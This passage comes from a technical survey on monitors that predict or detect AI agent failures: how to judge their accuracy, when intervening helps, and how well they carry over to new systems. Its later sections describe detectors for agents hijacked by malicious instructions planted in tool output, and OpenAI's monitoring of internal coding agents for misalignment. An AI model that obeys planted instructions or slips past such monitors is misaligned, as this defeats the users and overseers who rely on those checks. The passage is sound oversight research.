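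The rule requires calibrated probabilities. If an alarm doesn't provide them, its precision can replace p, because precision is the average probability of failure among flagged runs. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, the alarm flagged 120 failures and 980 successes, so acting on every alarm would be worthwhile only if B were more than eight times C.

Overall precision is an average, so some alarms can be much less reliable than it suggests. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor for coding agents and tested it at several false-alarm limits. For the model Qwen3.6-27B, precision was 76% at the 5% limit and 59% at the 25% limit. The looser limit flagged an additional 25% or so of all runs, and only half of these extra alarms were right. Raising the limit would therefore be worthwhile only if B were at least as large as C, although the overall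 precision of 59% suggests that a smaller B would be enough.

### An accurate alarm that lowered success

The loss from disturbing good runs can be much larger than operators expect. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict after each step whether an agent would fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data, although the data came from only 21 tasks. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

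The researchers tested three agents on HotPotQA, on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, and on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. They tried each kind of intervention with and without adjusting the predicted probabilities for overconfidence, which gave four versions. The table compares the success rate without intervention with that of the best version:

| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Best of four versions |
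|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

Intervention never helped on the first two benchmarks, and it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by at least 25 percentage points on each. It helped slightly on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. The GAIA results are less certain because they cover only 30 tasks.

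Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the cost rule:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r is the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The change is positive when p > d ÷ (r + d), which is the earlier rule with r in place of B and d in place of C. This condition applies to the policy as a whole, so false alarms and poor corrections both increase d.

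They recommend estimating these numbers in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. The intervention rescued 12% of failures and ruined 56% of successes, so it would help only if the failure rate was above 82% (0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56)). The pilot predicted a benefit, and on all 202 tasks the best version gained 2.8 points. The 56% figure, d, is a rough estimate because so few runs succeeded.

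Better prediction would not have solved the problem. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, every threshold the researchers tried, from 40% to 90%, lowered the success rate. The monitor gave 51% success at its usual threshold, and intervening equally often at random gave 49%. Even if the system had intervened only in runs that were going to fail, the success rate would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the agent. Always picking the better of two finished runs would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

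Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded straight away. An agent that had the right answer often abandoned it after a rollback and started an unnecessary search. Part of the harm therefore seems avoidable by waiting a few steps before intervening. The interventions were also very simple. More specific corrections might do less damage, though longer explanations written by the agent's own model made MiniMax-M2.1 worse.

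### Stopping, restarting, asking a person or switching model

An operator can respond to an alarm in several ways, with different values of B and C:

| Action | Gain if the run was failing | Loss if the run was fine |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The compute that the rest of the run would have used | The whole success |
| Restart | A chance of success on a new attempt | Extra compute, and the success if the new attempt fails |
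| Ask a person | The failure avoided, if the person recognises it | The person's time and a delay |
| Switch to a stronger model | A better chance of success | A higher price, and possibly a disrupted run |

Stopping a run early can save compute but cannot solve any additional tasks. At a 5% false-alarm limit, Wang and colleagues' monitor saved 15% to 20% of all tokens across four models, compared with 10% to 12% for a rule that used only the number of steps. In *BAGEN* (2026), a run ended when the agent's own model estimated that it could no longer finish the task. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Ruan and colleagues let the operator choose what share of successful runs must be allowed to finish, then divide the permitted number of wrongly stopped runs among several early checks. With a target of 90%, this saved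 1.5 to 8.8 times as much compute as the best single check.

The cost of monitoring can cancel out these savings. Liang and colleagues show that stopping runs early lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of running costs saved exceeds the monitoring cost plus the share of successes lost. When Claude Opus 5 monitored a coding agent, it saved 16% of the running costs but added 45% in monitoring costs. Liang and colleagues' own small monitor was far cheaper. It lowered the cost per solved task by 24% in the setting where it stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded. Whether that is a good result depends on how much a solved task is worth, which the cost per solved task doesn't measure.

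Restarting can solve more tasks, especially if the new attempt can use work from the old one. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of restart on 100 coding tasks, with five runs of each task. With false alarms limited to 25%, restarting from nothing raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. Giving the new attempt the stopped run's code edits, which it could inspect, apply or ignore, raised the rate to 71.8%. The edits also made false alarms less harmful: when the alarm stopped a run that would have succeeded, the new attempt failed 8.8% of the time with the edits, compared with 27.5% from nothing. Restarting with the edits used 44% more tokens than running without an alarm, while restarting from nothing used 18% more.

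Dubey got a larger gain with simple checks, such as recomputing a total from the tool results, which flagged 55 of 120 runs, all of them wrong. The system took each flagged run back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and told the agent which check had failed. This rescued 45% of the wrong runs, compared with 16% when the agent tried again without being told anything, and overall success rose from 52% to 73%. But the checks only work where software can verify the result, and a retry does not help if the tool is broken, because the agent gets the same faulty response again.

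There seems to be little evidence on how well handing a run to a person works. Gao did not measure the work of reviewing alarms, and the restart studies did not test a handover. If a person can look at a paused run and let it continue unharmed, C is close to zero and the rule becomes p > K ÷ B, where K is the cost of one review. With the 11% precision of the earlier example, a reviewer would check about nine runs for each failure found, or around three hours of work at 20 minutes per run. That could be reasonable for an agent that can delete a live database, but not for one whose failures waste only a little compute.

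In the CURA experiment, calling in a stronger model at the alarm solved as many failed tasks as using it to plan from the start, which gives some support for switching models. Instead of a full switch, Wang and colleagues tested having Claude Sonnet 4 advise a coding agent during the run. The advice raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. An operator who upgrades the agent may therefore have to reconsider what the alarm triggers, even if the alarm remains just as accurate.

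## Telling failing runs apart from hard tasks

A score can predict failure well by tracking task difficulty, without detecting anything wrong with the run in progress. This is the main pitfall in testing a bundle of signals on recorded runs. An operator who stopped runs because of such a score would stop attempts at hard tasks, including some that were about to succeed.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, which EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues published in October 2026, illustrates the problem with two coding tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor never looks at a run and simply gives it the failure rate of its task, which is 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. There are ten failed and ten successful runs in total, so AUROC compares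 100 pairs:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right order |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong order |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |

A tied pair counts as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9) ÷ 100, or 0.90. Within each task, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. The predictor gives the one successful attempt at the hard task the same 90% risk of failure as the nine failed ones.

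### Splitting AUROC into two parts

Pooled AUROC, the kind that most studies report, compares runs from all tasks together. It is a weighted average of two other figures:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × between-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same agent. If task u has Fᵤ failed and Sᵤ successful runs, then:

w = Σ(Fᵤ × Sᵤ) ÷ (ΣFᵤ × ΣSᵤ)

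In the Django example, w is (9 + 9) ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.18, and the between-task AUROC is 81 ÷ 82 ≈ 0.988. The overall AUROC is then 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 ≈ 0.90, the same as before.

As the number of tasks grows, w, the share of pairs that come from the same task, becomes tiny. In one collection of 500 coding tasks with ten attempts at each, w was 0.068%. If a monitor there went from guessing to perfectly separating failed from successful attempts at the same task, but ranked different tasks as before, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003. Pooled AUROC is therefore almost useless for measuring whether a monitor can tell that a particular run is failing.

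### Testing on repeated runs

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues used four public collections in which agents had attempted the same tasks several times:

| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Same-task pairs (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 0.0088% |
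| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10,000 | 500 | 0.068% for Laguna-XS.2 |

Within-task AUROC uses only the tasks that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which made up 22% to 41% of task-model pairs.

The researchers scored each SWE-agent run by how often the same model had failed its other attempts at the task. This score, which used no information from the run itself, had an AUROC of 0.945 when runs from all tasks were pooled, but only 0.50, which is chance level, when runs were compared within the same task. The highest AUROC they found for any published monitor was 0.941, on a different set of tasks.

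An operator rarely has a record of earlier attempts at a new task, but can often guess its difficulty. On LiveClawBench, the difficulty tier and subject area that the benchmark's makers assigned to each task predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for predictors that read the run. The guess can also be poor, as on SWE-agent and SWE-rebench, where the task description and the code repository's name gave AUROCs of only about 0.60 and 0.62.

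The researchers then trained predictors on the first few turns of each run, using features such as message length, error words, repetition and the variety of tools. They kept the tasks used for training and testing separate. On SWE-agent, the within-task figure started near chance and rose:

| Turns observed | Runs compared | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
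| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

When the researchers followed the same 63,657 runs from the first turn to the tenth, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 to 0.598, so the rise doesn't come only from short runs dropping out of the later rows.

On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty, while the pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. On LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.54. Knowing how a model's other attempts at a LiveClawBench task had ended gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding everything in the current run raised it only to 0.923.

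### Published monitors and internal activations

These predictors were fairly simple, so the researchers also tested monitors that other groups had designed. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) presents a monitor that turns recorded runs into a map of states and the transitions between them, and reports AUROCs of up to 0.94. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues rebuilt it and got 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the original 0.799. After one turn, the rebuilt monitor's pooled AUROC was 0.565 and its within-task AUROC was 0.507.

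*EarlyEval* (2026) predicts outcomes early to make benchmark testing cheaper. On SWE-rebench, its released software had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Attempts at the same task are indistinguishable at that point, so this score reflects differences between tasks. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps and still below 0.58 at the end of the run. Dubey's statistical monitor was also close to guessing for the first 30 steps on these runs, and later reached a within-task AUROC of 0.55 to 0.57.

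A model's activations might contain signs of failure that its behaviour does not show. The researchers fed the recorded text of the Latent Programming Horizons runs back through the two models and trained probes on the activations from four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. The mean within-task AUROC was near chance, at 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. The activations predicted the length of the run so far and the code repository almost perfectly. For Laguna-XS.2, three simple measures of length had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at every checkpoint. Their within-task AUROC was 0.50, so length also mainly identified hard tasks.

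A fault in the probes is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers added a feature that contained the outcome, the AUROC was 1.000, and with shuffled outcomes it was close to 0.5. But the test could have missed a weak signal. For Laguna-XS.2, the standard error was 0.0193, so the smallest value that the test would detect 80% of the time was:

0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554

The researchers could easily have missed a true within-task AUROC of 0.53. To save memory, they also left out Laguna-XS.2 runs longer than 16,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for the longest runs.

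Difficulty may therefore explain much of the early success of the probes that Ruan and colleagues trained, although their agents were also much smaller. Bulut reports a similar pattern for written reasoning in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026). A probe that predicted well across problems performed close to chance within a single problem, but a version adjusted for each problem found a modest signal later in the reasoning.

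### When stopping early pays

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues next asked whether a monitor would help an operator solve more tasks with a fixed budget of tokens. In their simulation, a policy repeatedly chose a task, drew one of that task's recorded runs at random and subtracted the tokens it used from the budget, until the budget ran out.

Choosing the right tasks made a large difference. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 53 tasks when they were taken in turn. It solved 162 when the selection favoured tasks it seemed likely to solve with few tokens, judged partly by another model's results, and 173 when the selection used the true success rates.

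Stopping runs early did not help. The researchers let the rebuilt *Automata* monitor stop Laguna-XS.2 runs after five turns, on 250 tasks not used to set its threshold. Adding early stopping to good task selection reduced the average number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but all of these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Without task selection, stopping runs early was no better than taking the tasks in turn.

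The researchers simulated monitors with different within-task AUROCs to find out how accurate a monitor would need to be. Stopping runs early began to increase the number of tasks solved at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and at about 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens, though it did at 25 million.

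The required accuracy is probably so high because good task selection already avoids most of the runs that would fail. Failures are rarer among the remaining runs, so a larger share of alarms are false, and each false alarm throws away a solved task.

These thresholds apply to an operator who shares one budget among many tasks and is free to leave the hard ones unsolved. A customer-service desk can't ignore customers with difficult problems. An operator who wants to prevent a deleted database is also weighing different harms and benefits, and might accept a much weaker alarm. The simulation also favoured task selection, because the policies used each task's average cost across all recorded runs.

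### Where the signals may still help

An operator who can recognise hard tasks can send them to a stronger model or a person before the run begins. Using task difficulty to predict failure is also legitimate in *EarlyEval*, which is meant for developers who repeatedly test new versions of an agent on the same benchmark. Its early predictions shift the measured success rate by about one to two percentage points, and the paper recommends complete runs for published scores. But a predictor that relied only on difficulty would miss the improvement if a new agent solved tasks that all earlier agents had failed.

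Signals also become stronger later in a run, as the SWE-agent results show. On the Latent Programming Horizons runs, behavioural features were close to guessing early on but had a within-task AUROC of 0.656 on complete runs. A late alarm can still hold back a bad result, even if it saves little compute.

Failures seem easier to predict in weaker agents. Across the 17 LiveClawBench models, more capable models tended to have lower within-task AUROCs (a correlation of −0.66). The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. These estimates are rough because the collection contains only 1,000 same-task pairs, about 59 per model. But the same pattern appears in the SWE-agent runs after ten turns, where the AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. If this pattern holds for current agents, a monitor tested on an older agent will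 probably do worse on its successor.

A monitor can also learn from pairs of runs of the same task. Wang and colleagues collected 11 runs of each of 500 coding tasks and matched successful runs with failed runs of the same task at a similar stage. Part of the training used this penalty:

penalty = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))))

Here s₁ is the monitor's success score for the successful run and s₂ is its score for the failed one. The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal and falls as s₁ rises above s₂. Both runs are of the same task, so recognising that the task is hard does not reduce the penalty.

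The results on 100 unseen tasks suggest that the monitor learned something from the runs. With false alarms limited to 15%, it caught 58.1% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures. A version that could not see the agent's recent steps caught 44.9%, and a rule based only on the number of steps caught 40.7%. These figures pool different tasks, so they do not measure how well the monitor separates failing runs from successful runs of the same task.

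Paired training may not be enough to make early warnings reliable. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor to rank SWE-agent runs of the same task, but its within-task AUROC after five turns was only 0.547. Wang and colleagues' monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, which might be one reason it works better.

### Checks for a test on recorded runs

A test of a run-by-run alarm needs several runs of each task by the same agent, and enough tasks with both outcomes. If an agent solves a task with probability q, the chance that r attempts include at least one success and one failure is:

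1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ

If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten. Extra attempts also make the estimate of within-task AUROC more precise. With one failed and one successful run for each of 100 tasks, a useless score will usually have a within-task AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60. With five of each per task, the range narrows to about 0.46 to 0.54.

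All runs of a task should be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the predictor can memorise which tasks tend to fail. A predictor can still estimate the difficulty of a task it has never seen, so splitting by task does not remove the effect of difficulty. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that used only task properties and had an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen coding tasks.

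Checkpoints should be set at fixed step counts rather than at percentages of the finished run. Suppose a successful run takes 20 steps and a failed one takes 80. At the 25% mark, the successful run is at step 5 and the failed one is at step 20, so a predictor could separate them just by counting steps. A live monitor would not have that advantage. The rebuilt *Automata* monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark, but 0.566 at a fixed checkpoint where it had seen a similar number of turns. Final run length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614. Changing the checkpoint therefore removed about half of the monitor's apparent advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

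Warning times given as shares of a run can also be hard to interpret. *TRACER* (2026) reports that its score for customer-service agents typically passed the alarm threshold within the first 3.3% to 12.5% of the run, while other measures often took 25% to 60%. In a 16-step run, 12.5% is only two steps, so an alarm that early may well reflect the task's difficulty rather than anything the agent has done.

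The score should also beat a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far. If it does not, the other signals may add nothing. A score that beats the baseline may still reflect task difficulty, because hard tasks can also produce more errors, more doubt and more unusual screens.

Finally, an evaluator can shuffle the outcome labels among the runs of each task, which keeps each task's number of failures the same, and repeat the whole test. If the within-task AUROC doesn't fall to about 0.5, the test has a flaw. Shuffling also shows how much of the pooled AUROC comes from task difficulty. In the Django example, the run-blind predictor still scores 0.90 after the shuffle because it uses no information about individual runs.

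### Applying the checks to three studies

| | CURA | PrefixGuard | *Last Step Matters* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per task | 1 | About 7 to 386 on average, from several agents | 8 per model |
| Separate tasks for training and testing | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Checkpoints | Step count | Every step | Share of the finished run |
| Length-only baseline | Yes | No | No |
| Within-task AUROC | Impossible to calculate | Possible but not reported | Possible but not reported |

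None of the three includes a shuffled-label test in its main results.

CURA passes most of the checks. Kumar and colleagues compared it with alarms based on tokens and steps, and its advantage at the looser false-alarm limits suggests that it measures more than length. But they had only one run per task, so they cannot show that it separates a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Much of its accuracy may come from task difficulty. Before the agent took its first action, a score based only on the gate's check of whether the task was possible had an AUROC of 0.69. Adding the plan and the first 15 steps raised it to 0.81, so about three-fifths of the final score's advantage over guessing was present before the agent started.

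The later reruns do not fill this gap, because a stronger model intervened in many of them. Repeating the original experiment nine more times on all 361 tasks would have cost only about $420, at the paper's average costs of $0.085 for a solved task and $0.312 for a failed one.

PrefixGuard's test shows that an alarm can work on new runs of familiar tasks, which is relevant to a company whose agent handles the same requests every day. But every test task also appeared in training, and the outcomes of other attempts at a task can be a strong predictor of failure. In τ²-Bench data that seem to include the same runs, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found that these outcomes predicted failure with a median AUROC of 0.855.

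Task difficulty cannot explain all of PrefixGuard's results. With a three-step horizon, the monitor has to separate the last steps of a failed run from earlier steps of the same run, so the task doesn't change. The step count could help it do this, so a step-count baseline would be especially useful here. In the phone-support example, the monitor also gave different risks to two attempts at the same task. Huang and colleagues could test whether this is typical by calculating the within-task AUROC from their existing runs.

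The deep-research study has eight attempts by each model at every question, but *Last Step Matters* pools the questions when it calculates AUROC. Pooling can give a high AUROC to a signal that cannot distinguish between a model's attempts at the same question. The diversity of a model's eight answers is such a signal, and its pooled AUROC on BrowseComp was 0.84 for both models tested. The high AUROC of stated confidence at the end of a run could therefore be partly due to question difficulty.

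The paper partly controls for difficulty by grouping BrowseComp questions according to how many of GLM-4.7's eight attempts succeeded. In the middle group, with three to five successes, a predictor based only on question difficulty could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.63. The agent's stated confidence reached 0.82 five steps after its last change of approach, so it must have contained information about the individual run. The hard group is less informative because it combines questions the agent never solved with questions it solved once or twice.

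The study's main finding, that confidence is a poor early predictor, is more secure because the likely biases run the other way. Pooling the questions, cutting runs at fractions of their final length and letting the same question appear in both training and testing would all tend to make early prediction look better than it is.

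## Testing the score on new systems and in live use

A score that passes all checks on recorded runs can still fail on a new model, because it was built from one agent doing one set of tasks. A new model may write more before each action, so an alarm for long output would go off in healthy runs. The useful signals can also differ between agents, as they did for the two desktop agents in CURA. New tasks bring tools that were missing from the training runs, and new users phrase their requests differently. External validation checks for these problems by applying a frozen score to cases from elsewhere. The cases can also change gradually while the score is in use, which is called drift.

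### Lost ranking and shifted scores

On a new system, a score may lose its ranking, so that failed runs no longer score higher than successful ones. Or it may lose its calibration, for instance because all the scores move up while the ranking stays the same. Suppose the scores of successful runs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and failed runs follow the same curve with a mean of 1.5. A threshold of 1.28 then gives a 10% false-alarm rate:

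| Agent | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Recall after resetting to 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 59% | 10% | – |
| New, all scores higher by 1 | 0.86 | 89% | 39% | 59% |
| New, failed runs score like successful ones | 0.50 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Resetting the threshold fully repairs the shifted scores, and it takes only successful runs from the new agent. It can't repair lost ranking, because when failed and successful runs have the same scores, recall equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold. An operator who looked only at successful runs would miss this problem, since the false-alarm rate in the last row is still 10%. Noticing it takes labelled failures from the new system.

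A change in the base rate makes the predicted probabilities wrong even if the signals behave as before within failed runs and within successful runs. The correction uses odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate)

Suppose a score corresponds to a 30% risk of failure in a setting where 20% of runs fail. In a setting where 2% fail, the same score corresponds to odds of 0.43 × (0.0204 ÷ 0.25) = 0.035, or a risk of about 3.4%.

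### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a regularised regression with the same weights at every hospital, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

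Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) applied the model to 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 (7%) of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Even if each patient set off only one alert, staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and late in getting antibiotics.

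Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the gap between Epic's results and the study's came from the outcome labels, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers accepted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called a definition based on billing codes alone "imprecise". The model also used antibiotic orders as a signal, although a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

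*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the Epic sepsis model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A new threshold could not have fixed this, because the model's ranking was weak.

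Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital trains on its own records using a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The old version kept running silently in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases differed greatly between sites:

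| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold for 60% recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Michigan would miss more than 40% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold. The score ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its precision was lower there than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. These figures exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available.

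The alert burden remained high, at 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one when the researchers counted every score above the threshold and required sepsis to follow within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### Moving a monitor to another agent

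When an AI agent changes, its monitor can lose both its calibration and its ability to rank failing runs above healthy ones. After Dubey moved a monitor to another small model, with the same tasks and tools, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. A new threshold would not have fixed the ranking, but refitting the monitor on the new model's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The refit needed no examples of failure, so this kind of lost ranking may be easy to repair if the operator notices it.

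Dubey also tried the unchanged monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another research group. The AUROC was 0.745, but the alarm caught only 4.8% of the failures. Most of the failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong, which left too little time for the evidence to accumulate.

*Automata from Agent Traces* reports smaller losses. Its failure predictors lost an average of 0.05 to 0.15 AUROC when moved between four models on τ²-Bench, and their average AUROC stayed at or above 0.68. However, all four models had attempted the same tasks, so the signal that carried over may have been task difficulty.

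Changing the users can affect how well a signal detects failures as much as changing the agent. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a language model played the customer in airline and retail tasks. One signal measured how much a run's text differed from the text of successful runs. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with another model in the customer's role. With the same change, the AUROC of a signal from the agent's activations rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810.

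Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) report the largest drops in performance on new data, in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They studied agents that had obeyed malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The detectors scored finished runs, so they detected failures rather than predicting them, but the problem of moving to new data is the same. Five detectors trained on AgentDrift, a set of computer-generated runs, had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. When trained on other AgentDojo tasks instead, they scored between 0.74 and 0.996.

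The detectors could do well on AgentDrift or AgentDojo by picking up traces of how each benchmark's makers produced the data. The text "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's harmless training runs and in under 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A detector that read the full text scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo.

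Detection was worse with unfamiliar tools even within AgentDrift. When the researchers hid all the tool names, the AUROC of a detector that read the sequence of tool calls fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. A version trained with a fifth of the tool names hidden at random did better, with an AUROC of 0.794 and a false-alarm rate that stayed at or below 7%.

In a separate test with a whole subject area left out of training, a simpler detector had false-alarm rates of 50% to 72%. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled runs to reset its threshold, aiming to restore the original share of alerts, but the rates only fell to between 22% and 31%.

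AlignmentCheck, a monitor that needed no training on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.93. It uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves a goal the user did not set. Its developer had evaluated it on AgentDojo before, so the AUROC may be somewhat too high. If 2% of runs were hijacked, only about 10% of the monitor's alerts would be right with an open-weight model and its standard decision rule.

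### Staged failures and natural ones

Natural failures are scarce, so researchers often test monitors on failures they have caused themselves. Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real runs for this reason in *CatchBench*. They also describe a useful check of whether a simple program can pick out the altered runs by traces of the editing. If it can, a monitor could do the same without recognising the fault.

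Dubey's monitors did much worse on natural failures. Dubey collected 30 runs without planting anything, and 11 failed. In seven the agent stopped, in three it made up a count, and in one it mixed in unsupported information. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts, and their AUROCs for all 11 failures were between 0.31 and 0.42. With so few runs, random scores could easily give AUROCs in that range. The agent's text was also more random than in the runs used to fit the monitors, which may explain part of the drop.

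A five-line program caught all seven silent stops, with no false alarms, by checking whether the last step was empty or an unfinished tool call. Dubey then planned a larger test of invented facts and decided in advance that it would need at least ten cases. The 55 new runs produced only two, so the test could not show whether the monitor worked. Even a well-run small trial may produce too few natural failures to test a monitor.

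Staged failures can also differ in kind from real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how well models find the cause of faults in data-processing systems. Its planted faults included broken structures and often produced visible errors, while the ten real incidents were almost all logic mistakes with no visible error, and no fault type appeared in both sets. The best of three models found the cause in 43% of the planted cases and 70% of the real ones. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so planted faults may be good enough for choosing between tools, but they are a poor guide to how often a tool will work. The study included only ten real incidents and measured diagnosis rather than warning.

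### Testing on recorded incidents

Developers can replay real incidents from their own records instead of staging them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes, followed by several layers of automated review and then human review. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has testers try to defeat it, and audits current internal traffic.

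SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, citing an earlier OpenAI disclosure, that a monitor covered tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and others they had not.

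This is encouraging, but employees can report only the failures they notice, so a monitor may catch all of those and still miss less obvious ones. Even catching 20 out of 20 reported failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that recall for such failures is above 86%. Recorded incidents also stop being a fair test once engineers have adjusted the monitor to catch them.

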